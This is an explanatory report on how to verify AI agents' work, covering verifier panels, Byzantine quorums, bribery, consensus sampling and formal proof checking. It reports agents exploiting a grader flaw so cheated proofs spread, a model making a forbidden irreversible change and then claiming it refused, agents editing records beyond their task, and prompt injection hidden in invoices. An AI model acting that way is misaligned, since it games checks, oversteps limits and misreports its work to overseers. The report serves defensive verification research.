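*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) shows why it is difficult to let verifiers correct their mistakes while stopping them from abandoning right verdicts. If a verifier can only accept or reject, changing its verdict does harm whenever the first verdict was right and helps otherwise. A program that could tell harmful changes from helpful ones would therefore have to know whether the first verdict was right, which would make the second round unnecessary.

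A program can still make an informed guess, for example from how confident the model was in its first answer. Hu measured how often such signals rank a right answer above a wrong one, where chance would give 50%. The best signals scored between 64% and 89%, depending on the model and the questions. One filter based on confidence blocked about 95% of the harmful changes, but it also blocked most of the helpful ones.

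A model's explanation for changing its answer is even less useful. A classifier that Hu trained to identify harmful changes from these explanations did no better than chance. An experiment by Batra and colleagues suggests a reason. They interrupted agents that had just read the others' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. In 48.5–65.4% of the cases where an agent later changed its answer, it already gave the new answer when interrupted, compared with 12.6–35.4% in the control. Agents may therefore change their answers first and then write reasoning that justifies the change.

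Because agents can't reliably recognise their own harmful changes, the outcome depends heavily on the group's initial answers. Hu ran groups of models on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Groups that started mostly right reached the right consensus 71–100% of the time, while those that started mostly wrong did so 0–32% of the time. Increasing the group size from six to 24 agents made no difference.

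### Designing the exchange

The company can seal the first verdicts by storing all five before any verifier sees another's. This prevents the early mistake in the "INV-1047" example from influencing the first vote. Verifiers can still conform later, as the agents in Batra and colleagues' debates did after first answering separately, but the stored verdicts preserve a count that the exchange can't affect. If the vote on a pair goes from 3–2 to 5–0 without new evidence, the company should still treat it as close.

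It should also record each objection along with the document or figure behind it. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) examines whether groups of models lose important facts and minority concerns as they reach agreement, which would not be visible from the final verdict alone. If a verifier withdraws an objection, the record should show what was wrong with it. *Free-MAD* (2025), a debate method designed to reduce conformity, similarly instructs each agent to identify specific errors in the reasoning it reads. An agent may not adopt an answer just because most agents hold it, and must keep its own if it can't tell whether the others are right. These rules can preserve wrong first answers as well as right ones.

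Mansuri and colleagues found that agents benefited more from discussion when told to answer honestly, and less when told to value cohesion. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies on their conference reviewers, including using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity, but none both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

The company could also assign one verifier to argue against the majority. Even a single dissenting voice may help, because Hu found that models abandoned right answers about 2.2 times as often when the other answers they saw were unanimously wrong as when they were mixed. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites evidence that people assigned to play devil's advocate can struggle to argue convincingly for points they don't believe. It also describes an experiment in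 which a language model in that role helped human teams make better risk predictions under some conditions. An assigned objector will argue against right verdicts as well as wrong ones, so the company should leave the objector's verdict out of the count and ask it for claims that someone can check.

Those claims can determine what evidence to add between rounds. If the objector argues that the two cleaning payments cover different months, a program can fetch both invoices and send them to every verifier before the next vote. If one invoice is for March and the other for April, the company can reject the pair without another vote.

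## Voting when some verifiers are dishonest

A verifier can also give a false verdict on purpose. A recovery firm that earns a share of every refund may accept false pairs, and a supplier that wants to keep a double payment may bribe a verifier to reject a true one. A supplier could also hide instructions to AI verifiers in the text of an invoice, an attack known as prompt injection. The verifier then gives the verdict the supplier wants, even though its operator is honest. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may behave arbitrarily, including by lying or colluding.

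A few dishonest verifiers can make a small panel much less accurate. In a panel of five, for example, suppose each honest verifier is like those used earlier, accepting 90% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones, independently of the others. The dishonest ones always vote for the wrong verdict.

| Dishonest verifiers | Majority rule: wrong outputs accepted | Majority rule: right outputs rejected | All five must accept: wrong outputs accepted | All five must accept: right outputs rejected |
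|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% | 41% |
| 1 | 18% | 5.2% | 0.2% | 100% |
| 2 | 49% | 27% | 0.8% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 4% | 100% |

Requiring unanimity keeps out most wrong outputs but lets a single hostile or overcautious verifier block all work. *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (2026), which proposes a language for dividing software work between people and agents, reports this trade-off in a simulation with five validators, where honest ones were right 70% of the time. Under unanimity, the false-pass rate was 2.2% with three compromised validators and 14.8% with four.

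### Why tolerating one dishonest verifier takes four

The table assumes that one trusted party collects the votes, so nobody can vote twice. Without such a party, a dishonest verifier can tell different people different things. Suppose the company's accounts office and its bank each record the pairs that the verifiers have approved. Byzantine fault-tolerant protocols are designed to stop the two records from contradicting each other.

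Three verifiers are too few if one may be dishonest. A dishonest verifier may stay silent, and the others can't tell silence from a slow connection, so the quorum can be at most two. Suppose the first verifier honestly accepts a pair and the second honestly rejects it. The third, which is dishonest, sends a signed acceptance to the accounts office and a signed rejection to the bank. The accounts office then has two acceptances and the bank has two rejections, so their records contradict each other.

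With four verifiers, at most one of them dishonest, and a quorum of three, two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both reach a quorum. Any two groups of three of the four verifiers share at least two members, because 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. At most one of those two is dishonest, so at least one honest verifier belongs to both groups. An honest verifier signs only one verdict on a pair, so the two groups can't have signed opposite verdicts. The three honest verifiers can still form a quorum if the dishonest one doesn't respond.

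The same argument works for any number of dishonest verifiers $f$. With $n$ verifiers and a quorum of $Q$, two quorums share at least $2Q-n$ members, which must be more than $f$. The quorum must also be reachable when $f$ verifiers stay silent, so $Q$ can be at most $n-f$. Both conditions can hold only if $n$ is greater than $3f$. The smallest panel therefore has $3f+1$ verifiers and a quorum of $2f+1$. Tolerating two dishonest verifiers takes seven verifiers in total, with a quorum of five.

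### An honest quorum can still be wrong

The overlap argument shows that honest participants won't record opposite verdicts, but not that the verdict they record is true. If four honest verifiers all treat "INV-1047" and "1047" as different invoices, they will reject a real duplicate, and both offices will record the same mistake. He and Yu (2026) study this kind of failure in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, where "honest" means only that a verifier follows the voting protocol.

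They prove that no rule based only on counting signed verdicts can prevent it, because the same signatures could appear whether the output is right or wrong. The protocol also needs some connection to the facts, such as a trusted program that checks the output. Failing that, it needs a limit on how many honest verifiers will accept the same wrong output. Let $w$ be that limit, and let $u$ be the largest number of honest verifiers that will fail to accept a right output. The quorum must then satisfy three conditions:

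$$Q > f + w, \qquad 2Q - n > f, \qquad Q \le n - f - u$$

The first keeps wrong outputs from reaching a quorum, the second prevents contradictory decisions, and the third lets right outputs through. With four verifiers, one of them dishonest, and a quorum of three, $w$ can be at most 1 and $u$ must be 0. Two honest mistakes plus one dishonest vote would accept a false pair, and a single honest verifier that wrongly rejects a true pair can block it if the dishonest one stays silent. Six verifiers with a quorum of four can tolerate one dishonest verifier along with either two honest ones that accept the same false pair or one honest one that rejects a true pair.

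Errors that honest models share can make these conditions impossible to meet. He and Yu give an invented example with seven verifiers, one of them dishonest. If all seven run the same model, up to five honest verifiers might accept the same wrong output ($w = 5$) and up to two might fail to accept a right one ($u = 2$). Blocking wrong outputs would then require a quorum of seven, but a right output would be guaranteed only four acceptances. In their more varied panel, $w = 2$ and $u = 1$, and a quorum of five works.

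The company would have to estimate $w$ and $u$ from labelled cases, and the estimates would hold only for similar cases and with a stated probability. A few hundred examples can't show that the panel fails only once in a million decisions. An attacker may also choose cases that the models tend to get wrong. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, lists fault tolerance as an unsolved problem when validators are both error-prone and open to attack. He and Yu's conditions partly address this problem, but they depend on estimates that will be hardest to obtain for rare failures.

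### Signing verdicts before an action runs

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes using such votes to control agents that manage cloud computing systems. The agent can only propose a change, which it submits with the conditions that must still hold afterwards and a log of the evidence it used. A program scores how much harm the change could do and selects two to seven AI validators. The selection rule limits how many validators can come from one model family and how correlated their past errors may be. It also gives them different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator.

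Each validator works in isolation, without network access or permission to change the system. It signs a record containing its verdict and digital fingerprints of the proposed change and the evidence, so nobody can reuse the signature to approve something else. Riskier changes need approval from validators with more combined weight, and validators in critical roles can veto them. A change runs only after a separate program, called the gate, checks the signatures and repeats the selection to confirm that the right validators voted. The company could use the same arrangement to stop an agent from sending a refund demand until the panel has signed its approval.

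He and Yu tested a prototype on invented scenarios, such as deleting old backups or opening a database to the internet. These results come from 370 scenarios that they had not used to tune the system, with five runs of each:

| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Proposing agent reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
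| Full design with a mixed panel | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The typical delay was between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds, depending on the risk.

Some of the improvement in this comparison may come from better validators rather than from mixing models, because the single-model panel used a small, fast model while the mixed panel could also draw on two leading models. Removing the diversity requirements from the full design raised unsafe approvals to 6.9%, and removing the vetoes raised them to 3.7%. In a simulation where the validators' errors were fully correlated, the rate was 8.4%.

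The scenarios also came from templates, and programs with explicit rules assigned the correct labels before two people checked them. Decisions without such clear rules could be harder for the panel. The signatures reliably show which validators approved a change and what they reviewed, but a validator can still sign a mistaken verdict.

### Whether language models can reach agreement

The overlap argument assumes that honest participants follow the protocol exactly. Language models often fail to do so when they have to coordinate through conversation. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent in a group a number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to agree on one of these starting numbers. No number was better than any other, and the game ended early if two-thirds of the agents voted to stop.

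Even when Berdoz and colleagues included no dishonest agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B, and it fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Merely warning the Qwen3-14B agents that some participants might be dishonest reduced the rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Adding dishonest agents made agreement rarer still, mostly because groups ran out of time. The dishonest agents seldom got the group to settle on an invalid result.

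In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) found that ordinary software can largely prevent dishonest agents from blocking agreement. They tested 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B alongside dishonest ones that tried to keep the group divided. Two dishonest agents among 17 are well within the theoretical limit for reaching agreement, but the honest agents agreed in only zero to eight of ten trials, depending on the randomness setting. When a program removed the two highest and two lowest proposals before each agent saw them, the honest agents agreed in all ten trials at every setting.

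The filter worked so well partly because the dishonest agents proposed extreme numbers. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker who stayed within the honest agents' range might get past it. The filter also wouldn't help with accept-or-reject verdicts, which have no extremes to remove. Both experiments used small models, so stronger ones may coordinate better, but the company doesn't need to rely on that. It can let models judge the pairs while conventional software checks signatures, counts votes and enforces the quorum.

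### How invalid proofs spread among 100 agents

A group can also come to rely on wrong results that a faulty check accepted. In *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, Constantin (2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. The conjectures were written in Lean 4, a language in which software can check proofs. Agents could send messages and post on a public board. Whenever a solution passed the grading program, the system added it to a library that all the agents could study.

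In just under an hour, the agents solved 37 of the problems. Then one agent found a flaw that made the grader accept solutions that didn't prove the stated conjectures. The method spread through the shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had passing solutions for the rest of the problem set. The agents had been told not to cheat, but according to Constantin, 14% of them did. About a quarter of the agents responded by auditing solutions, boycotting the library or filing complaints.

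*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) examines how accepting a cheat helps cheating spread among agents. A warning from an honest agent worked before the system accepted a cheat, but largely failed afterwards. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying. Rejecting a cheat from the start gave only partial protection, because many agents that saw the rejected cheat in the shared record still cheated. If the company's agents share a record of accepted pairs, the record should therefore mark reversed decisions clearly. Otherwise, mistakenly accepting one of the cleaning supplier's monthly bills could set a precedent for the rest.

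### Peer, independent and designated juries

In December 2026, DeepMind researchers posted a follow-up, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, in which agents could sanction one another. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), the experiment again had 100 agents and 71 conjectures, but most agents ran on the newer Gemini 4 models. The researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions. Without the governance tools, 44–50% of proofs were fraudulent. With the tools, juries of agents retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender, without punishing any honest agents.

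When dishonest agents coordinated, however, a bloc of about half the agents could take over peer juries and use them to expel honest agents. Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeovers better, although EconoTimes does not report by how much.

Peer juries are vulnerable to blocs of dishonest agents. Suppose the system draws five jurors at random from 100 agents and follows their majority. If 33 agents belong to a dishonest bloc, it will hold a majority on about 20% of juries. If 50 belong, it will hold a majority on half. If it then uses those juries to expel ten honest agents, its share rises to about 61%, and each further expulsion makes the next one easier. Larger juries reduce the bloc's control only while it is a minority of the agents.

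A jury from outside the group avoids this feedback, because a bloc can't gain seats by growing or by expelling its opponents. A designated jury with fixed members avoids it too, but whoever appoints the members has great power over the outcome. For the invoices, the company could let the competing vendors of its agents judge one another's work, bring in jurors with no connection to the vendors, or give the job permanently to its audit department. A bloc of vendors would find it hard to outvote the audit department, but a dishonest manager there could approve anything.

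*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) shows the harm a single dishonest judge can do in a simulated society of AI agents from three organisations. Over five runs in which a dishonest host decided every complaint, an agent from one organisation committed 71 offences. The host upheld none of the 42 complaints that agents filed, but it upheld all 55 false reports against innocent agents. When the other organisations judged instead, they upheld none of the 55 false reports, and the system blocked every attempted offence.

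### Paying verifiers to vote with the majority

Many blockchain networks try to keep verifiers honest with money. Each verifier deposits a stake, earns a reward for approved work and can lose some of the stake as a penalty. If nobody knows the right answer in advance, the network may reward verdicts that match the majority. This is meant to lead verifiers who can't coordinate to vote for the truth, because each expects the others to do the same.

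But this rewards a verifier for predicting the other votes, whether or not it checks the output. Suppose 90% of the reported pairs are true, and four verifiers check them with the error rates from the first table. A fifth verifier will be in the majority on about 89% of the pairs if it checks just as carefully, and on about 91% if it accepts every pair without looking. It therefore earns more by not checking, even before counting the cost of the work. If all five accept every pair, they will always agree and always receive the reward.

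The company can reduce this temptation by mixing in pairs it already knows to be true or false and paying verifiers for correct verdicts on those. Many of these hidden test pairs need to be false. If half are false, a verifier that accepts everything scores 50%, while a careful one scores about 85%. If only a tenth are false, accepting everything scores 90%, slightly better than the careful verifier's 89%.

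Penalties also stop deterring false votes if enough verifiers collude. When three out of five vote for a false verdict, they are the majority and keep their stakes, while the two honest verifiers may lose theirs. A briber can exploit this by promising a generous payment to anyone who votes for the false verdict and ends up in the minority. If all the verifiers believe the promise, they have a reason to vote that way, the false verdict wins, and the briber owes nothing.

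*Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty* (2026), a study of blockchain protocols, questions the usual assumption that more than two-thirds of validators are honest. Validators take part for profit, so even those who mean no harm may break the rules if a bribe pays more than following them. Standard security proofs offer no guarantee in that case. By contrast, some protocols that re-run the computation need only one honest checker to expose a false result.

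Requiring a deposit for each verifier makes it expensive for one person to register thousands of them under fake identities and outvote everyone else, but a wealthy participant can still buy many votes. If one owner controls 40% of a large pool and the network draws five verifiers at random, the owner will have a majority on about 32% of panels.

### GenLayer's validator votes

GenLayer is a blockchain network whose validators use language models to decide questions that ordinary blockchain programs can't, such as whether a flood damaged an insured house. According to GenLayer's *Optimistic Consensus Mechanism*, the network normally picks five validators at random and makes one of them the leader. The leader proposes an answer, and the others judge whether it meets criteria set by the application's developer. If a majority agrees, the network accepts the answer provisionally. Anyone affected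 can appeal within a limited period, which brings in more validators and another vote.

GenLayer's *Validators and Validator Roles* explains that validators stake tokens to earn the right to vote and receive rewards. GenLayer's *Core Concepts* lists "slashing" (confiscating staked tokens) as part of the system. How strongly slashing encourages validators to guess the majority depends on what they lose tokens for. A penalty for missing a vote would be much less harmful than a penalty for disagreeing with the majority.

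GenLayer claims that the chance that all the validators are wrong is "very low", and that prompt injection is exponentially harder against a varied set of unknown models. It offers no measurements to support either claim. The first claim also understates the risk, because three wrong validators out of five are enough to approve a wrong answer.

The validators may also share errors, as the nine judges in Kohli's study did. In GenLayer's flood example, the leader checks a news site such as the BBC's, and an error there could mislead every validator that relies on the same report. Kohli's study didn't measure GenLayer's error rate, but its results give buyers good reason to ask for one.

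An appeal to a larger panel helps only if the panel's members are likely to be both honest and right. *Accord* (2026), a design for paid juries on the Solana blockchain, treats honesty and accuracy as separate properties. Its appeals make bribing a majority more expensive, but they improve accuracy only if the honest jurors meet the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem.

### Abstaining when models disagree

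The methods above count verdicts on a finished output. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead compares how likely each model was to produce the output. This can stop dangers that nobody could find by inspection, such as a message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. A dishonest model that hides such a message will give its picture a much higher probability than honest models would.

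Their algorithm works with $k$ models, of which the user assumes that at least $s$ are safe, without knowing which:

1. It picks one model at random and has it generate an output.
2. It calculates the probability that each of the $k$ models would have produced exactly that output.
3. It divides the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities by the average of all $k$, and returns the output with a probability equal to this ratio.
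4. If it doesn't return the output, it starts again. After $R$ failed attempts it abstains.

Suppose a user has three models and assumes that two are safe. If the three models assign probabilities of 0.8%, 1.0% and 1.2% to an output, the ratio is 0.9/1.0, so the algorithm returns that output 90% of the time. If a dishonest model assigns a probability of 30% to its own output and the other two each assign it 0.00003%, the algorithm returns it about three times in a million.

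Kalai and colleagues prove that the algorithm's chance of returning an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average for the $s$ safest models. If those models average one unsafe output in a million and $R$ is 10, the limit is one in 100,000. This limit holds even if the safe models are a minority. However, the algorithm is guaranteed to usually give an answer only if the safe models are a majority and have enough likely outputs in common. If only one model is safe, an attacker can make the algorithm abstain every time.

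The overlap between two safe models is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lower of their two probabilities. If this overlap is at least 0.2 and there is one other model, the chance of abstaining after $R$ attempts is at most $0.9^R$. This limit is 35% for ten attempts and 4% for 30, but going from ten attempts to 30 also triples the limit on unsafe outputs.

In a small test with images, one of three sources hid a credit card number in every picture. Choosing a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no such pictures in 30 trials. Its abstention rate fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. The attack was deliberately simple, and 30 trials can't rule out a failure rate of several per cent.

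The method is harder to use for long reports, because two honest models may almost never write the same text. It also requires access to the models' output probabilities. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) tries to reduce abstentions by saving the rejected candidates. If every attempt fails, the algorithm either abstains or returns a saved candidate, depending on a coin toss.

Short verdicts suit consensus sampling better. If two honest models accept a pair with probabilities of 90% and 80%, their overlap is 0.8 for acceptance plus 0.1 for rejection, or 0.9. But if the pair consists of two of the cleaning supplier's monthly bills, both models are probably wrong, and the guarantee limits the risk only to a multiple of their high error rate. A prompt injection that works on every model would defeat the algorithm for the same reason. When the algorithm abstains, the company should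 send the pair to a clerk rather than treat it as rejected, because no decision would suit a supplier that wants to keep a double payment.

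## Checking the result directly

A direct check compares an agent's output with evidence, such as bank records. If a company's bank records show that the money left only once, the company did not pay twice, even if five verifiers voted that it did. A direct check doesn't require verifiers whose errors are unrelated, but the evidence must be accurate, and the check tests only what its author specified.

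### Why checking can cost less than producing

Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku can take a long time to solve, but anyone can confirm a finished grid by looking for repeated digits. Similarly, an agent searching 40,000 payments for duplicates faces about 800 million possible pairs. A program can rule out most of them at once, but the agent still has to deal with mistyped invoice numbers and regular monthly bills. Checking the 60 pairs it reports takes at most 120 look-ups.

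Preparation can make a check even less work. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics competition and a good set of test cases for a programming problem. The company could ask its largest suppliers for statements once and use them to check the work of every agent it tries.

Other outputs take as much work to check as to produce, or more. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. An agent's report with a hundred loosely worded remarks about suppliers would also be slow to check.

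Checking that the list is complete also takes a lot of work. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in mathematics, where a program can confirm that a proposed example works, but most open problems require a proof of a general statement. "No other payments are duplicates" is a general statement too, so looking up the 60 pairs can't confirm it.

### Querying the records

The script that compares each reported pair with the bank's records and the supplier's statement should also confirm that neither transfer was returned. The company still has to trust those records and the person who wrote the script. Its own ledger is weaker evidence, because a clerk may have recorded one transfer twice.

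If an agent can change records, a program can check its work by comparing the final database with a correct version prepared in advance. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) does this for 507 business tasks, such as handling returns and insurance claims, and lists the fields that differ. For 30 of the tasks, the database can't show everything that matters, so the agent's final message must also meet a written pass-or-fail criterion.

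Comparing databases can expose actions that an agent denies in its reply. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) gave agents a task in which they were supposed to stop and wait for a review board's approval before making an irreversible change. In 12 of 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the change but said it had refused. A verifier that relied on this statement would have passed all 12 runs. The behaviour was largely specific to that model. Two other models made forbidden changes in a combined total of 16 runs, and did so openly in 15 of them.

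A database query can also miss unwanted changes. The benchmark that Khurdi used already had queries for this task, but they checked only whether an incident had been reopened and whether the restricted change was still at the right stage. In 20 runs, three models altered records they should have left alone. The queries passed 18 of those runs because the agents had edited descriptions, notes or plans, which the queries didn't check. Khurdi caught these cases by comparing the whole database before and after each run. If the invoice agent could mark payments as disputed, the company should likewise check every payment, not only the 120 on the list.

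The evidence must also be current and come from the right place. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) presents EvidenceNet, a system that decides whether agents have finished reconfiguring a computer network. It queries the routers after the change and records where and when it got each answer. On 45 recorded attempts, its decisions always matched a separate evaluation of the network, which found that 32 had succeeded and 13 had failed.

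Zhang and colleagues then gave the system 27 sets of evidence that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, contained a swapped record or predated a fault. A check of the content alone accepted all 27, while EvidenceNet's rules about source and age rejected them all. In the invoice example, a bank export from last week would still show a supplier as overpaid even if the refund arrived yesterday. These rules can't help if the source itself returns false data, so EvidenceNet relies on the routers returning accurate data.

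### Running tests

A test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares its output with the expected answers. Suppose the agent writes a script that the company will use every month to find duplicates. A test could confirm that the script matches "INV-1047" with "1047" when the other details agree, but doesn't match the cleaning supplier's March bill with its April one. The company has to trust that the expected answers are right, that the test cases resemble real payments, and that the agent can't alter the tests.

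Tests can also examine a running system. In the benchmark from *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), agents repair faults in business software, and programs test whether each repair works. The programs send fresh traffic to the software for three minutes and measure errors and delays. They also restart the affected service or trigger the fault again to see whether the repair holds, and check that the agent has not damaged data or changed anything outside its task. An agent that emptied a queue to make a backlog disappear would therefore fail. According to Fu and colleagues, these checks reject reports of repairs that never happened.

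Fu and colleagues also test their checks. For every task, a known correct repair has to pass and doing nothing has to fail. The company can test its script the same way, using some pairs already known to be true and some known to be false. This would expose a script that accepts everything.

Even widely used tests can be badly wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks that developers had used to measure their models. Engineers judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken, and a separate review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 (27.4%). Some tests were too strict and rejected working code over details missing from the instructions. Others covered too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work could pass. For 9.4% of all tasks, this second problem was the one the engineers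 named most often. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark.

### Comparing a quotation with its source

When an agent quotes a document, a program can search the document for the quoted words. This takes little computation and catches invented quotations, provided the program has the right version of the document and ignores differences in spacing and punctuation.

Finding the quoted words in a document doesn't show that the document supports the agent's claim. Suppose the agent lists a pair and quotes the supplier as writing "the second payment is a duplicate". Those words appear in the supplier's email, but the full sentence is "We do not accept that the second payment is a duplicate", so the supplier is disputing the agent's claim.

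Looser matching creates other errors. A search for "1047" will also match "INV-10472", which is a different invoice. The company can avoid this by removing prefixes such as "INV-" and then comparing whole invoice numbers. But it then has to trust the rule for removing prefixes, because two branches of one supplier may issue different invoices whose numbers differ only in the prefix.

A person or a model usually has to read a passage to judge whether it supports a claim. A program can reduce this work by first rejecting quotations that don't appear in the document, then showing the reader each remaining one with the sentences around it. The reader must still trust that the document is genuine and that its author was right.

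### Checking a formal proof

Software can check every step of a formal proof. In Lean, the language of the DeepMind experiment, a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and what has already been proved, so nobody has to judge whether the argument is convincing. Someone still has to confirm that the proof establishes the intended statement and that nothing has interfered with the checker.

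*FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) gives an example of a proof that Lean accepts but that establishes too little. The greatest element of a set must belong to the set, and no other element may be larger. If an agent redefines "greatest" to require only membership, every element of the set qualifies, even though the theorem still reads the same.

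A proof can also rest on assumptions that nobody has proved. Lean lets users mark a gap with the word "sorry" and carry on, and any later proof that uses the unfinished result inherits the gap. Lwin therefore lists the axioms behind each proof and, under a strict policy, allows only three standard ones. In one test, agents using GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 100 software-verification tasks under the benchmark's rules but only 88 under the strict policy. Existing code in the projects could have caused such failures, since it sometimes already contained gaps. Lwin's system also takes a digital fingerprint of each proof so that an agent can't submit a different file from the one that was checked.

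The benchmark in *OEIS Open* shows how to keep a proof checker out of an agent's reach. It consists of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which an earlier research team had translated into Lean. A model succeeds by proving a conjecture or its negation. Because the agents can run commands on their own computers, they could try to tamper with Lean, its mathematical library or the statement of the conjecture. Adamczewski therefore divides the work between three isolated environments, none of which has network access:

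1. The agent writes its proof in the first environment. Only the text of the proof leaves it, so tampering with the software there achieves nothing.
2. A clean copy of Lean compiles the proof in the second. Lean can run arbitrary code while compiling, so this step is kept away from the program that gives the verdict.
3. In the third, a program called SafeVerify passes every part of the compiled proof through the kernel again. It also compares the theorem and its definitions with a trusted copy and rejects any non-standard axiom.

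These precautions address weaknesses like the grader flaw that spread among DeepMind's agents. Adamczewski still has to trust the kernel, SafeVerify and the isolation between the environments.

SafeVerify accepted Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to 147 of the conjectures. Adamczewski then ran the model's submissions through Comparator, a checker that other developers had built independently for the same purpose. Comparator rejected the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean versions had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had rejected only for lack of computing resources, so the total fell to 144. The change is small, but it shows that a second checker can correct both false acceptances and false rejections, even when the first is carefully designed.

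Neither program can check whether a Lean statement matches what the mathematician meant. Reviewers for the earlier team found no mistranslations in the 44 conjectures its system solved, but a sample that small can't rule out an error rate of several per cent. Adamczewski thinks that some of the 492 are probably wrong and that wrong statements are easier to prove. If so, wrong statements will make up a larger share of the solved ones than of the full set. For example, if 2% of the statements were wrong and a model could prove all of those but only 29% of the rest, about 6.6% of its accepted proofs would be of wrong statements.

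For the invoices, a formal proof could show that a script finds every pair of payments with the same supplier, amount and cleaned-up invoice number, but not that these payments are duplicates, because that depends on what the supplier delivered and billed.

### Passing the check but missing the goal

An output can pass every test and still be unacceptable to the people who asked for it. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI models. The changes attempted tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which uses automated tests to check whether a change fixes a reported problem. Nearly all had passed those tests. The maintainers said whether they would accept each change, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

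Maintainers don't always agree about which changes to accept, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved 68% of these. After adjusting for this, METR still found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Averaged over the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the score from the tests.

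Some of the rejected changes worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to check. Others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the reported problem, so the tests had also missed functional errors. METR stresses that the agents had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. But a test still can't detect a fault that its author didn't think to look for.

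A simple check for the invoices would have the same weakness. If it confirms only that two payments went to the same supplier for the same amount, all the cleaning supplier's monthly bills will pass. An agent that revises its list until it passes will have no reason to remove them.

Writing a more complete check takes judgment. Matsakis (2026), in *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, expects programmers to leave agents the tedious work of turning requirements into formal statements. The agent then influences what counts as correct as well as doing the work. Some requirements are also hard to define precisely. Matsakis gives the example of a rule requiring a warning to be displayed prominently on every relevant form. A program can confirm that the warning is there, but whether it is prominent is a matter of opinion.

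### Defects that the rules anticipate

Rules are most useful against defects that have already been described exactly. In another experiment with EvidenceNet, Zhang and colleagues compared rules with model verifiers. They took six dossiers of evidence from successful network changes and made four altered versions of each. One version contained an outdated snapshot, one attributed an output to a command the agents were not supposed to use, one included a later observation that contradicted an earlier one, and one presented a monitoring summary as raw router output.

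| | Clean dossiers accepted | Altered dossiers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier using GPT-5.4 mini | 6 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| Verifier using GPT-5.3 Codex Spark | 6 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| Rule-based checker | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 |

Each model judged every dossier three times and never changed its verdict. A company that collected all six verdicts on an altered dossier would have seen a unanimous vote to accept it. Repeating the check and adding a second model did not help, because both models missed the same alterations.

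The rule-based checker got a perfect score, but Zhang and colleagues had written its rules for exactly these four types of defect before running the comparison. The score shows that rules can catch defects anticipated in advance, but it doesn't show how the checker would handle a fifth type. The 24 altered dossiers also came from only six originals, and both verifiers used fairly small models. In practice, a program should check anything that a precise rule can express, such as the date of a bank export, instead of leaving it to a model to notice.

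Rules can also miss most errors without ever rejecting genuine work. In a simulation of citation checking, a program scored each source and deducted points for signs of unreliability, such as its age, a suspicious web domain or the language of conspiracy theories. Among 100 randomly drawn citations, it rejected 19 of about 52 fabricated ones and none of the genuine ones. Of the 81 citations it accepted, 33 (41%) were fabricated. By the odds formula, acceptance multiplied the odds that a citation was genuine by only about 1.6.

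Most of the fabrications passed because they had no obvious warning signs, although the test included some conspicuous fabrications that the rules were suited to catch. More importantly, the program never checked whether a cited source existed. Its rules were exact, but they measured only how suspicious a citation looked. A rule that rejects any pair whose payment number is missing from the bank's records would be just as exact and would test something that matters. The company can rely on such a rule to reject pairs, but it should treat the remaining pairs as undecided until other checks cover them.

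### Verifier agents that gather evidence first

Many requirements are too varied for fixed rules to check, but a model that only reads the agent's report may accept false claims. As a compromise, a verifier agent uses a model to work out what to check, then searches the records or runs tests before giving a verdict.

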